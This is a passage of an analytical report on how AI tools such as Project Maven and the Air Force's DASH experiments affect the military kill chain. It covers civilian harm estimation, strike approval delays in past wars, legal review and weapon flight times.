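Three other changes around the same time could each have increased the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the near-certainty rule (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and US forces began using private contractors more. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate those that Maven influenced from the rest. The study describes establishing AI's role across a large enough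 sample as "nigh impossible".

Maven may still have contributed to the harm. It was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so we would expect strikes to rise if it worked. Its early models were also often wrong, and Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. But the figures are equally consistent with looser rules causing all of the harm and with Maven causing some of it.

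Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, although the looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit. A Palantir spokesperson told the Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures for Somalia.

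The near-certainty rule reportedly ended about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Airwars could get a somewhat cleaner comparison from its existing records by comparing only the strikes from those nine months with the later ones, which would remove much of the effect of the rule change. But the sample would be even smaller, and the growing use of contractors could still distort the result.

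## Estimating civilian harm and choosing the weapon

Once a force has identified a target, staff still need exact coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of how many civilians the strike would hurt. Computers have helped with these calculations for more than twenty years. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes a team at the air headquarters for the invasion of Iraq that used computer models to predict how a weapon would affect each target. Gathering the information for such models, above all who is near the target and when, usually takes longer than running them.

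### Coordinates and weapons

A guided bomb can land in the wrong place because its guidance is slightly off or because the coordinates are. In their 2015 instruction on collateral damage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff combine the two errors like this:

E = √(W² + C²)

W is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90 percent of the weapons land. C is the equivalent distance between the target's recorded coordinates and its true position. If W is 5 metres and C is 12, E is 13 metres. Reducing W to zero would lower E only to 12 metres, whereas reducing C to 5 would lower it to about 7. Tools that measure coordinates faster, as SRA expected GRIDLOCK to do, therefore help only if the coordinates are also accurate.

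Weaponeers have several ways to reduce the harm. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself or enter the target building before it explodes, so earth or walls absorb most of the fragments. Fragments fly mainly forwards, so the direction of attack matters too. Moving the aimpoint a few metres can put a neighbouring house out of range. Software can try many combinations of fuze, direction and aimpoint in seconds, but each has drawbacks. The safest direction for civilians may take the aircraft over air defences, and a bomb aimed at the edge of a building may leave it standing.

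Sometimes choosing the better weapon means waiting for it. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a case from 2010, when Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, saw an Army convoy in Afghanistan come under fire from buildings in a town. He and his wingman could lawfully have dropped 500-pound bombs, but they expected the bombs to destroy the neighbouring buildings too. The enemy fire was doing little damage, so they held off, and an AC-130 gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

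### The five levels of a damage estimate

The official American method for collateral damage estimation (CDE) is in the CJCSI 3160.01 series of instructions. In the 2015 edition, the method has five levels. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

At each of the first four levels, an analyst takes a hazard radius from a table, draws it around the target and looks for anything protected inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009) lists apartment blocks among the protected objects, along with any building whose purpose is unknown. If the area is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where the radius is usually smaller but the attack is more restricted. For guided weapons, the levels work like this:

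| Level | What the analyst uses | Restriction if the result is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest radius of almost any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | The largest radius of any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius of a particular warhead and fuze setting | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The radius when the warhead explodes underground or inside the target, given the type of building nearby | That warhead or a smaller one, normally with a delayed fuze |
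| 5 | An estimate of the number of casualties | The chosen weapon, sometimes only by day or by night |

Level 1 also includes checks that can stop the process or skip part of it. The analyst stops if the target has not been positively identified. Level 5 is compulsory if the target also serves civilians or if attacking it would release a toxic cloud. For a toxic cloud, the analyst must also send the case to a specialist agency. If the newest image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must warn the commander of the extra risk.

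At Levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open outside the radius has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, so its radius depends on blast damage to buildings. A market or playground inside the Level 3 area therefore requires a Level 5 estimate.

At Level 5, the analyst makes this calculation for every affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

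The casualty factor is 1 for outdoor areas and for buildings within the inner half of the hazard radius. It is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special events such as religious holidays, and compares them with a cut-off set for the operation.

If the total for at least one time is at or below the cut-off, the estimate is low, but the force may have to attack at that time. If every total is above the cut-off, the result is "5 High", and the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision unless they have delegated it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such cut-offs are critical because they force a discussion of which civilian casualties are acceptable.

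No public source appears to give a time for each level. The 2015 instruction says only that a trained analyst can produce an estimate quickly, with or without an automated tool. For fleeting targets, it also allows a rougher "field" estimate, which an aircrew or a controller on the ground usually gives by voice. Field estimates normally leave out Level 4.

### A workshop beside a block of flats

Suppose an enemy assembles rockets in a one-storey workshop, and the narrow end of a six-storey block of flats is 80 feet from the aimpoint. The military keeps the real hazard tables on a classified network, so the radii, population figures and cut-off in this example are invented.

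The flats are inside the hazard area at Levels 1, 2 and 3. At Level 4, a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuze has a radius of 100 feet, which still reaches about a fifth of the block, so the analyst goes on to Level 5. The block measures 100 by 50 feet. Its six floors add up to 30,000 square feet, of which 6,000 are affected. The regional table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, and only the outer half of the radius reaches the flats. The estimates are therefore:

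Night: 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties

Day: 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties

If the cut-off is five, the force may attack only by day. Once someone has outlined the buildings and chosen the weapon, a computer can produce this result in well under a second.

Suppose a drone crew watching the workshop sees eight civilian employees arrive in the morning. The workshop counts as dual-use, so the estimate has to include all eight. The day figure rises from 3 to 11 and the night figure stays at 6, so both are above the cut-off. A strike that the rules previously allowed now needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

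Software can look for an alternative just as quickly. A smaller bomb with a 70-foot radius would not reach the flats, so the night estimate would fall to zero if the workshop is empty then. But somebody has to find out when the employees go home. If they work from eight until six, watching one full working day takes ten hours and would not show whether there is a night shift on Thursdays.

The number of people in the flats is uncertain too. If displaced families have tripled that number, the night estimate for the first bomb should be 18 instead of 6, and the formula would not reveal the mistake. The method also leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which could be severe in a building full of rockets.

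According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a refined casualty estimate is valid only while the force maintains its identification of the target and its information about people's routines. The drone may therefore have to stay until the strike.

### Tests of software that proposes weapons

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for this kind of planning in a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For DASH 2, the second experiment, six companies and one military team built software to match weapons to targets. The developers watched crews working without AI and designed their tools based on what they saw. The Air Force then compared crews with and without the software.

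Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalls in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

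Claude said that not all the options were viable. For example, the software could propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, though an experienced weaponeer would probably notice this at once. If 70 percent of the options are usable, a crew checking them one by one will find a usable one after about 1.4 checks on average (1 ÷ 0.7). Even a fairly error-prone tool could therefore save most of the 16 minutes.

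AI saves less time if its errors are hard to spot or if the crew tries to read every solution. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reading 300 solutions would take 50 minutes.

DASH 3, held in autumn 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel, covered whole courses of action, such as planning an air strike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their proposals were viable.

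The conditions favoured the software, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, acknowledges in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with unfamiliar data, about 20 pages of documents and an hour to solve them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all this material so that its software could read it. The 97 percent figure is the best tool's result, not the average for all the tools.

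Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. A 2026 follow-up called MASH combined several AI tools, and Ohlund said it showed that such tools can work together to accelerate the kill chain (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

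How much these minutes matter depends on the target. At the workshop, a drone can watch who comes and goes while staff choose the weapon. If the observation takes three hours, choosing the weapon in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes does not make the strike happen sooner. A launcher alone in the desert has no civilians around it to count, so a 16-minute delay could let it get away.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

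AI could reduce harm by finding civilians the staff would otherwise miss. In 2025 Palantir demonstrated its Collateral Concern Check, which searches databases for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the no-strike list, and commanders choose the other databases. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations and recent photographs. Another Palantir tool can scan reports, images and video for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects each finding.

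A tool like this might have prevented the strike on the school at Minab if the databases it searched had included the school's website or online photographs.

Automation could also improve the estimates for fleeting targets. If software could complete Level 4 in seconds, an aircrew that now gives a spoken estimate could check whether a smaller bomb or a delayed fuze would spare the house next door. The software would need data on what the house is made of, though, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that accurately identifying nearby structures is time-consuming. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, thinks AI could help by modelling local building materials and terrain more thoroughly. She also sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to assess carefully where civilians are.

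The main objection is that a fast estimate is no better than the information behind it. According to the 2015 instruction, automated tools need accurate positions for the sites on the no-strike list, and most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. A more precise blast radius would not prevent those incidents. At Minab, even a flawless estimate would have left out the pupils if it assumed the target was a naval building.

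Errors in AI labels can have the same effect. In Airwars' fictional scenario *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, software classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" because of their size and gait. If software mistook the eight workshop employees for fighters, the day estimate would drop from 11 back to 3 and the strike would appear within the rules. The scenario illustrates how such an error could spread, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

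AI is therefore most likely to reduce harm when evidence of civilians already exists and staff use the time they save to look for it. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, welcomes such tools but thinks policy caused more delay than a lack of information did. Planners told him that in 2015 it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. He blames the delay on rules that, for some targets, required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage. Better data could make commanders more confident, but rarely completely certain.

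Deptula also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these tools would not apply to many targets in a war with China, where forces might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, including bunkers far from civilians. A defence official disagreed, warning that speed would greatly increase the risk to civilians and that jamming could divert weapons onto them. Careful observation would be difficult at that pace, because watching 1,000 targets a day for three hours each would take 3,000 hours of drone time, or 125 drones over their targets around the clock.

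## Command approval and legal review

The person with engagement authority must approve a strike after staff have identified the target, chosen a weapon and estimated the civilian harm. A common claim is that AI software now makes these earlier steps so fast that human approval limits the speed of the whole chain. Summers (2026) similarly argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western forces cannot keep their present model of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, though he wants them to redesign the oversight rather than abandon it.

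When AI speeds up earlier steps, approval can come to take up most of the kill chain's time without getting any slower. Suppose finding and identifying a launcher takes 60 minutes and approval takes 45, or 43 percent of the total. If software cuts finding and identifying to 5 minutes, approval's share rises to 90 percent. To test whether this has happened in practice, we need to know how long approvals took before AI and what people were doing during that time.

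### Four delays that people call approval

When officers complain about slow approval, they may mean any of four delays. Preparation is the time spent gathering the pictures, evidence of identity, coordinates and damage estimate into a file the approver can read. Waiting is the time the file sits while the approver is asleep, in a meeting or busy with other targets. Deliberation is the time the approver spends weighing the strike. Legal analysis is the time a lawyer spends working out whether the strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

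Preparing the file is mostly administration, although deciding what to leave out takes some judgment. Waiting involves no judgment, and its length depends on who holds the authority and how busy that person is. Deliberation is almost entirely judgment. In legal analysis, a lawyer can look up the relevant rule or check the restricted target list, but has to use judgment to advise whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

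For example, suppose an approval takes 17 hours: six to prepare the file, ten of waiting, 40 minutes of legal analysis and 20 minutes of deliberation. Eliminating the legal analysis and deliberation would save one hour. A tool that prepared the file ten times faster would save more than five hours without shortening either. Accounts of real wars seldom give all four times, so analysts usually have to infer how the time was divided from who was waiting for what.

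### Kosovo, 1999

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, reviewed the Baghdad targets every day so that he could explain them to Washington. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he reported to his superiors but did not ask them to approve time-sensitive strikes beforehand.

Eight years later, more than a dozen NATO governments voted on possible targets in the air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia. Approving a fixed target took 14 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A long approval time does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes, because many targets can be under review at once. By Little's law, a force that wanted to strike 20 newly approved targets a day would need 280 in the approval process at any time (20 × 14).

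NATO does not seem to have had such a reserve. Kometer (2007), in *Command in Air War*, writes that NATO originally planned to bomb a limited set of targets until the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave in. When he did not, the air headquarters could bomb only the fixed sites its political leaders had approved. The headquarters' deputy director of operations recalled "looking for something to do in the daytime". Approval therefore limited strikes on fixed targets long before Project Maven existed.

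Legal analysis probably accounted for a small part of the 14 days, because lawyers had started early. Montgomery recalls in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell* that he was the legal member of the US European Command group that reviewed all fixed targets. He attended one of the first meetings of the Kosovo planning group in July 1998, more than eight months before the bombing began, and staff developed and refined sets of targets over the following months.

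Planners could not settle the disagreements between governments in the same way. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) mentions long debates over whether to strike Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. Faster software could have sent the same file to every capital at once, but the governments would still have disagreed about the purpose of the bombing.

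The approval rules for moving targets changed during the campaign. At first, pilots acting as airborne controllers could approve attacks on the targets they found in Kosovo. On 14 April, one of them mistook a column of civilian vehicles for a military one and directed an attack on it. Planners tightened the rules, and pilots gradually became so cautious that they asked headquarters about most targets, probably more often than they had to.

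The officers who answered usually had only a description over the radio, so they knew less than the pilot who was asking. Consulting them took time and added little evidence. A headquarters can contribute more when it has its own information. On 11 May, for instance, officers watching live Predator video directed two A-10 pilots to soldiers in a building and armoured vehicles in a barn.

In the last two weeks of the war, a Kosovar offensive drew Serbian troops into the open. Commanders now thought the likely military gain justified the risk, so headquarters again let the airborne controllers direct attacks within a specified area without asking first. This shortened approval without new technology.

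### Afghanistan, 2001

In one strike during the 2001 war in Afghanistan, a controller on the ground saw Taliban troops and tanks massed on a ridge. He measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the theatre command centre, which passed them to a B-52 above the clouds. The sequence took 19 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The controller could identify the tanks himself, and he had the authority to release strikes on such targets in that area.

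*Why Won't You Drop, Damn You!?* (Kindley 2004) describes a controller who came under fire from a building during the advance on Mazar-i-Sharif in November 2001. He read the building's coordinates to two F/A-18s overhead and cleared them to attack, but they dropped no bombs. A pilot had passed the coordinates to a radar aircraft, whose crew read them to the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia, which was checking them with Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Kindley writes that getting permission could typically take up to two hours.

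The aircraft was waiting for Tampa to confirm the coordinates and complete a collateral damage estimate, so most of this delay was probably spent on administration rather than deliberation. Kindley, a naval officer whose squadron flew in the war, argues that the published rules did not require Tampa's check because the controller's clearance was enough, and that the pilots, radar crews and officers on watch had all misunderstood the rules.

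Many of them also believed that satellite-guided bombs needed specially refined coordinates, which mainly Tampa could produce. Kindley traces this belief to a requirement meant for acquiring the bomb, not for using it in combat. He thought a slight error in the coordinates would hardly matter with the 2,000-pound bombs then in use. That is reasonable if the only concern is destroying the target, but it is a more doubtful reason to skip the check when civilians live nearby.

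Kindley heard the story from a junior officer who wanted to know what he should have done, and Kindley also listened to the controller's tape. His account is therefore good evidence of the incident but weaker evidence of how long approvals usually took.

Some of the caution may have come from orders. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the war, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. If so, crews may have kept following a restriction after it had lapsed, or verbal orders may have been stricter than the written rules.

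Gill (2004), in *Command and Control Considerations in Crisis Action Planning for Time Sensitive Targets*, also reports that the joint commander caused delays by keeping the approval of many targets for himself. The time difference made the delays worse because the staff in Tampa worked American hours, so forces in Afghanistan could not predict how much authority the senior officer on watch would have when they called.

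On the second night of the war, a CIA Predator followed a convoy that US commanders believed was carrying Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, watched the video in Tampa. Deptula and his commander, Lieutenant General Charles Wald, followed events from Saudi Arabia and had F-18s with laser-guided bombs 20 miles south of the convoy.

Their accounts of what went wrong differ. Franks recalls asking for aircraft to destroy the convoy on the road, and says the air headquarters could not arrange this quickly enough. Deptula remembers Wald trying and failing to reach Franks for permission. While they were still on the phone, a vehicle blew up because Franks had ordered the Predator to fire a missile at it. The survivors drove away in the other vehicles. Kometer concludes that none of the decision-makers knew the whole situation.

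The people involved already had plenty of live information, so a better file would not have helped. They did not clearly understand who would strike, and they had no working line to the person who could approve the strike. The head of the urgent-targets cell in Saudi Arabia told Kometer that getting permission from Central Command was often his team's biggest hurdle.

The lawyers' role that night is also disputed. Franks insists that his legal adviser agreed to each target. Insiders told the journalist Seymour Hersh that the command's lawyers had balked at attacking one of the buildings where the convoy stopped. Kometer could not reconcile the two versions, so the case is poor evidence that legal review made the Americans miss their chance.

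### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, Central Command decided who could approve which strikes. Gill explains that planners sorted urgent targets into categories by value and mobility. The air operations center could approve strikes on some, the commander of the air or land forces had to approve others, and the most sensitive went to the joint commander or the President.

Kindley reproduces a sample of such a matrix from a draft manual. It lets the leader of the aircraft on the scene strike one critical type of weapon immediately, with any aircraft available. The force must get approval from the coalition commander or someone higher before it isolates, captures or kills certain people. In Iraq, Franks's matrix also specified how much verification each class of target required. The crew of a radar aircraft could often direct attacks on mobile missile launchers in the western desert.

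With a matrix of this kind, staff no longer spend time finding out who can decide. It also moves some of the deliberation to the weeks before the war, when commanders can think about launchers in general without the risk that one will drive away before they decide. They cannot foresee every case, though, and a launcher parked next to a school may still need a separate decision.

Two attempts to kill Saddam Hussein took very different amounts of time. On 19 March, bombs fell six and a half hours after the CIA director received a tip, and the decision went to the President and the National Security Council. On 7 April, a B-1 bomber dropped four bombs on a house 45 minutes after a tip in Baghdad, and the decision went no higher than Franks.

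Approval accounts for only part of the five-and-three-quarter-hour difference. In March, leaders had to rework the plan for the entire war, and the aircraft were still on the ground. In April, the B-1 was already in the air waiting for a target. Saddam survived both attacks, so the faster decision did not produce a better result.

The cell at the air headquarters that handled urgent targets also handled routine cases. Kometer reports that in the first 21 days it worked on more than 3,500 targets, about 170 a day, and directed more than 2,100 attacks. Coordinating a mission took from minutes to hours. The cell had to validate the target, ask for more sensor coverage if necessary, find an aircraft and coordinate with the other forces.

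The cell influenced only a fraction of the more than 15,000 missions that supported ground troops or looked for targets in marked areas. The authority to attack on those missions generally lay below headquarters, so headquarters approval did not constrain most of them. Kometer thinks the cell would have taken part in more of these missions if it had had more sensors or been able to coordinate more targets.

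The drawback of delegation is that the checks pass to people with fewer tools. Kindley describes an F-14 crew in northern Iraq who found a column of tanks moving towards friendly positions. From the cockpit, they identified the tanks, checked for friendly troops and estimated the danger to civilians, then attacked within the rules. Kindley doubted that crews could do this reliably. He printed a typical infrared picture from such an aircraft and asked readers whether they could make out the tank, acknowledging in a footnote that he could not.

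British officers led some shifts at the air headquarters during the invasion, under stricter rules of engagement than the Americans. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied urgent targeting in the campaign, found that American leaders tended to press ahead, while the British reconsidered the risks and benefits before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage, and Fyfe thought the officers' more reserved approach had a good effect on a sometimes chaotic operation.

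The result fits the view that a pause for deliberation prevents mistakes, but it could also be due to luck. Suppose that the British shifts handled a third of the 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions, and that one mission in 200 normally went badly wrong. They would then have had about a one in four chance of a clean record without being any more careful (0.995^281). The stricter rules may also have kept the riskiest targets away from them, in which case the clean record would be due as much to the rules as to the extra deliberation.

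### The war against Islamic State

Approvals were slow again in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where planners told Deptula in 2015 that a target could take more than 45 days. To find out why, Beckett, an Air Force Reserve officer at the Air War College, interviewed five officers with direct knowledge of the process for *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (2020). They ranged in rank from lieutenant colonel to major general, and four of them thought deliberate targeting had been too slow. One recalled that for weeks his side could not get Central Command to approve its choice of weapons.

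Beckett found three main causes: too few analysts for the incoming data, too few sensors, and too many organisations checking the same targets. Drones were so scarce that generals had to settle arguments over who got them. Only the repeated checking, which the military calls vetting, is part of the approval step.

Early in the war, Central Command vetted targets from nearly 7,000 miles away. Coalition partners had their own requirements, and an American general said each target took several days of coordination with other US agencies and the Iraqis. Later, according to one interviewee, targets still passed through at least seven bodies. Another said separate organisations repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the collateral damage estimate.

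Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of reviewers matters so much. If *n* bodies look at a file in turn, and it waits *w* hours at each before a review of *r* hours, the total time is

T = *n*(*w* + *r*)

If seven bodies review a target in turn, each after an eight-hour wait, and each review takes half an hour, the process takes 59.5 hours, of which only 3.5 are spent on review. Software that made every review ten times faster would save about three hours. Reducing the number of bodies to three would save 34 hours. If all seven received the file at once, the total would fall to the time taken by the slowest, as long as none needed another's answer first.

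Reviewers can also send a file back with questions. If each of the seven accepts 95 percent of files at first reading, about 70 percent will get through without being returned (0.95^7).

Repeated vetting can catch more mistakes when reviewers work from different evidence. If two such reviewers each catch 80 percent of misidentified targets, together they will catch 96 percent. A second reviewer who only rereads the same file may add little. Allied governments also have their own reason to review targets, because they have to answer for attacks that they take part in or allow on their territory.

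Beckett hopes that automatic target recognition will speed up vetting, or perhaps make it unnecessary. It could well replace some duplicate intelligence checks. But the Iraqi government will still have to consent, and a partner with stricter rules will still want to apply them.

Beckett does not rank the three causes, and five interviews are too few to establish how much time each one added. His questions were broad, covering the whole targeting cycle, and he had no timed records to check interviewees' memories against. He quotes Brent McGurk, the presidential envoy to the coalition, as saying that the primary challenge was intelligence and target development, which come before approval. But a workaround called "Planned Dynamic" led to some strikes in as little as three hours, so a shortage of analysts and drones cannot fully explain why the normal route took so much longer.

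### The hundred-photograph file

A strike that needs permission from the president, the defense secretary or the Joint Staff may have to wait days or even weeks for it, according to Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War*. Staff may have to print material in secure locations and make a presentation for reviewers in the United States. In 2023, Brigadier General John Cogbill, who then worked on strikes at Central Command, described sending a PowerPoint slide with more than 100 top-secret photographs, along with background and intelligence. As people passed these files around, they could lose track of whether they had version 16 or version 17.

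The exercise, Scarlet Dragon Oasis, aimed to replace the file with shared live data. Cogbill wanted an approver anywhere in the world to be able to open a browser and see the same information as the commanders and the analyst. AI's role was mainly clerical. Colonel Molly Solsbury, who led a military intelligence brigade, gave the examples of cutting and pasting text and making sure the right people received an email.

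This approach makes the file quicker to prepare and leaves the decision with the same person. It can also improve the decision. Cogbill noted that civilians might approach a communications hub after intelligence officers had spotted it. Live video would show them, but a presentation made the day before would not. The approver might then want to watch for longer, so better information could justifiably slow deliberation.

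Defense One does not report how long an approval took with the new system, so the time saved is unknown. The days and weeks also apply to the most important targets, and Cogbill said tactical units could handle others themselves. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said some obstacles were not technical. Two organisations may have a working connection but no agreement to share the data, or their staffs may not understand each other's procedures.

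Live data also makes it easier for senior leaders to interfere. Gill cites the naval scholar Milan Vego, who complained that the joint commander in Afghanistan often used improved communications to involve himself in his subordinates' work. If a defense secretary can watch any strike, the staff may start waiting for his opinion on strikes that a colonel could have approved. A shared screen therefore works best with a matrix that specifies in advance who decides.

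### Whether a force may strike and whether it should

A lawful strike can still be a bad idea, so British targeting doctrine has separate legal and policy advisers, according to Summers. The legal adviser considers whether the force could strike the target in compliance with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether it should.

Summers gives the example of a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, whom intelligence has located in a compound in a crowded district. Staff have positively identified him, and the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement depends on, divide the coalition, or lose the trust of local people who provide intelligence.

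Software can help more with legal review, because legal review applies established rules to facts that a computer can partly collect. In the earlier example of a rocket workshop beside a block of flats, a lawyer needs to know what the enemy is using the building for, what the rules of engagement allow, which restrictions apply and how many civilians the attack might hurt. Palantir designed its Collateral Concern Check for targeteers, but its search for nearby schools and hospitals provides information that the lawyer also needs. However, the lawyer has no formula for deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive to destroy the rockets.

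If legal review took 15 minutes per target, a large campaign with 1,000 targets a day would need 250 hours of review daily, or about 31 lawyers working eight-hour shifts. If software gathered the rules and facts and cut the review to five minutes, about ten lawyers could do it. This would be a real gain if the ten minutes saved had been spent looking things up, but it would make the review less thorough if lawyers had used that time to question the evidence.

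Tollast and colleagues argue that safeguards such as legal review inherently slow targeting because they add steps, and that even automated safeguards cannot speed it up. This is true when the review comes last and everyone else is waiting for it. But skipping the review saves no time if it runs alongside a longer task, such as choosing the weapon. Advice on proportionality is the main part of the review that has to come later, because it depends on the damage estimate.

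Neither Beckett nor Cogbill gives a separate time for legal work. Beckett does not list lawyers among his three main causes of delay, and the officers who complained about Kosovo and Afghanistan mostly blamed political restrictions or distant commanders. This suggests that legal analysis was usually a small part of the delay, but only timed records could confirm it.

Policy review is harder to speed up because it has no fixed rules and often involves politicians. Tollast and colleagues, who spoke to British officials and officers, found that ministers had become used to close involvement in sensitive operations. This was mostly manageable in counter-terrorism campaigns, where a planned operation might take place once every few weeks, but it would be impossible in a large war. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, and a minister who spent one minute on each would need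 50 hours.

Most of these decisions would therefore have to pass to officers in the field, some of them quite junior. Tollast and colleagues think that existing procedures already allow for this and that the main obstacle is habit. Ministers may become more reluctant to delegate, because the damage from a mistaken strike now appears on social media at once and the public expects them to answer for it. Ministers will still make some decisions on very sensitive targets in any case.

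### Which targets wait for approval

Human authorisation is not always the step that limits the pace of strikes. It does not seem to have limited the daily number of strikes on Iran in 2026, since many of the targets came from an existing list and the rate later seemed to follow the supply of aircraft and munitions.

AI could make approval the slowest step for mobile targets that a headquarters cell has to approve. If detection software had sent the cell in Iraq 1,000 targets a day instead of about 170, most would have waited in a queue, gone unexamined or received a much shorter review. For politically sensitive targets, approval was often the slowest step long before AI, so finding them sooner would mostly lengthen the wait for approval.

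The limits in this table are inferences from the wars above, and individual cases will differ.

| Type of target | Example | What usually limits the strike | What software can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeting, with delegated authority | Tanks on an Afghan ridge in 2001: 19 minutes | Getting a sensor and an armed aircraft close enough | Recognising the target and passing on its coordinates |
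| Mobile, with approval by a headquarters cell | Urgent targets in Iraq in 2003: minutes to hours | Confirming the target, preparing the file and the cell's workload | Preparing the file and making checks that use existing data |
| Politically sensitive | Fixed targets in Kosovo in 1999: 14 days on average | Waiting for senior officials or allied governments to decide | Preparing the file and sending it to everyone at once |

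## Weapon travel time and damage assessment

After a strike is approved, the weapon still has to reach the target, and then someone has to assess the damage. Claims about AI's speed usually leave out these two steps, called engage and assess. Major General Daniel Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2003 that data links cannot produce a nine-minute kill chain when the aircraft is 20 minutes away. His point applies equally to AI.

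Software can still help a force work within this limit by leaving more time for the flight. Suppose the force aims to strike within nine minutes, the staff's work takes five, and a jet is already in the air, flying at 950 km/h. The jet has four minutes left, so it can reach targets up to 63 km away, an area of about 12,600 square kilometres. If software cuts the staff's work to two minutes, the jet has seven minutes and can reach targets up to 111 km away, an area of about 38,600 square kilometres, or three times as much.

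### Flight times over 200 kilometres

The table compares five weapons over the same distance. The slowest is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers. It cruises at 100–120 km/h, according to Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, who drew partly on Russian examinations of wreckage. Russia's jet-powered Geran drones reach up to 500 km/h, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). The speeds for the cruise missile and the jet are typical round figures. The ballistic missile's time comes from the textbook formula for an object thrown as far as possible at a given speed:

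T = √(2R/g)

R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance and the powered climb, so real flights differ somewhat. PBS's *Ukraine fires 400 drones toward Moscow as Zelenskyy grapples with protests* likewise reports that Russian ballistic missiles reach Kyiv in minutes.

The last three columns assume that all the steps before launch take 20 minutes, and that software cuts them to two.

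| Weapon | Speed (km/h) | Flight time (minutes) | Total before software | Total with software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet drone | 110 | 109 | 129 | 111 | 1.2 |
| Jet-powered Geran drone | 500 | 24 | 44 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 850 | 14 | 34 | 16 | 2.1 |
| Jet already in the air | 950 | 13 | 33 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Ballistic missile | about 3,600 on average | 3.4 | 23.4 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

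The same software makes the ballistic missile's kill chain more than four times faster but hardly changes the Hornet's. Quicker staff work therefore makes the kill chain only slightly faster for a force with slow weapons, unless the force moves those weapons closer to their targets.

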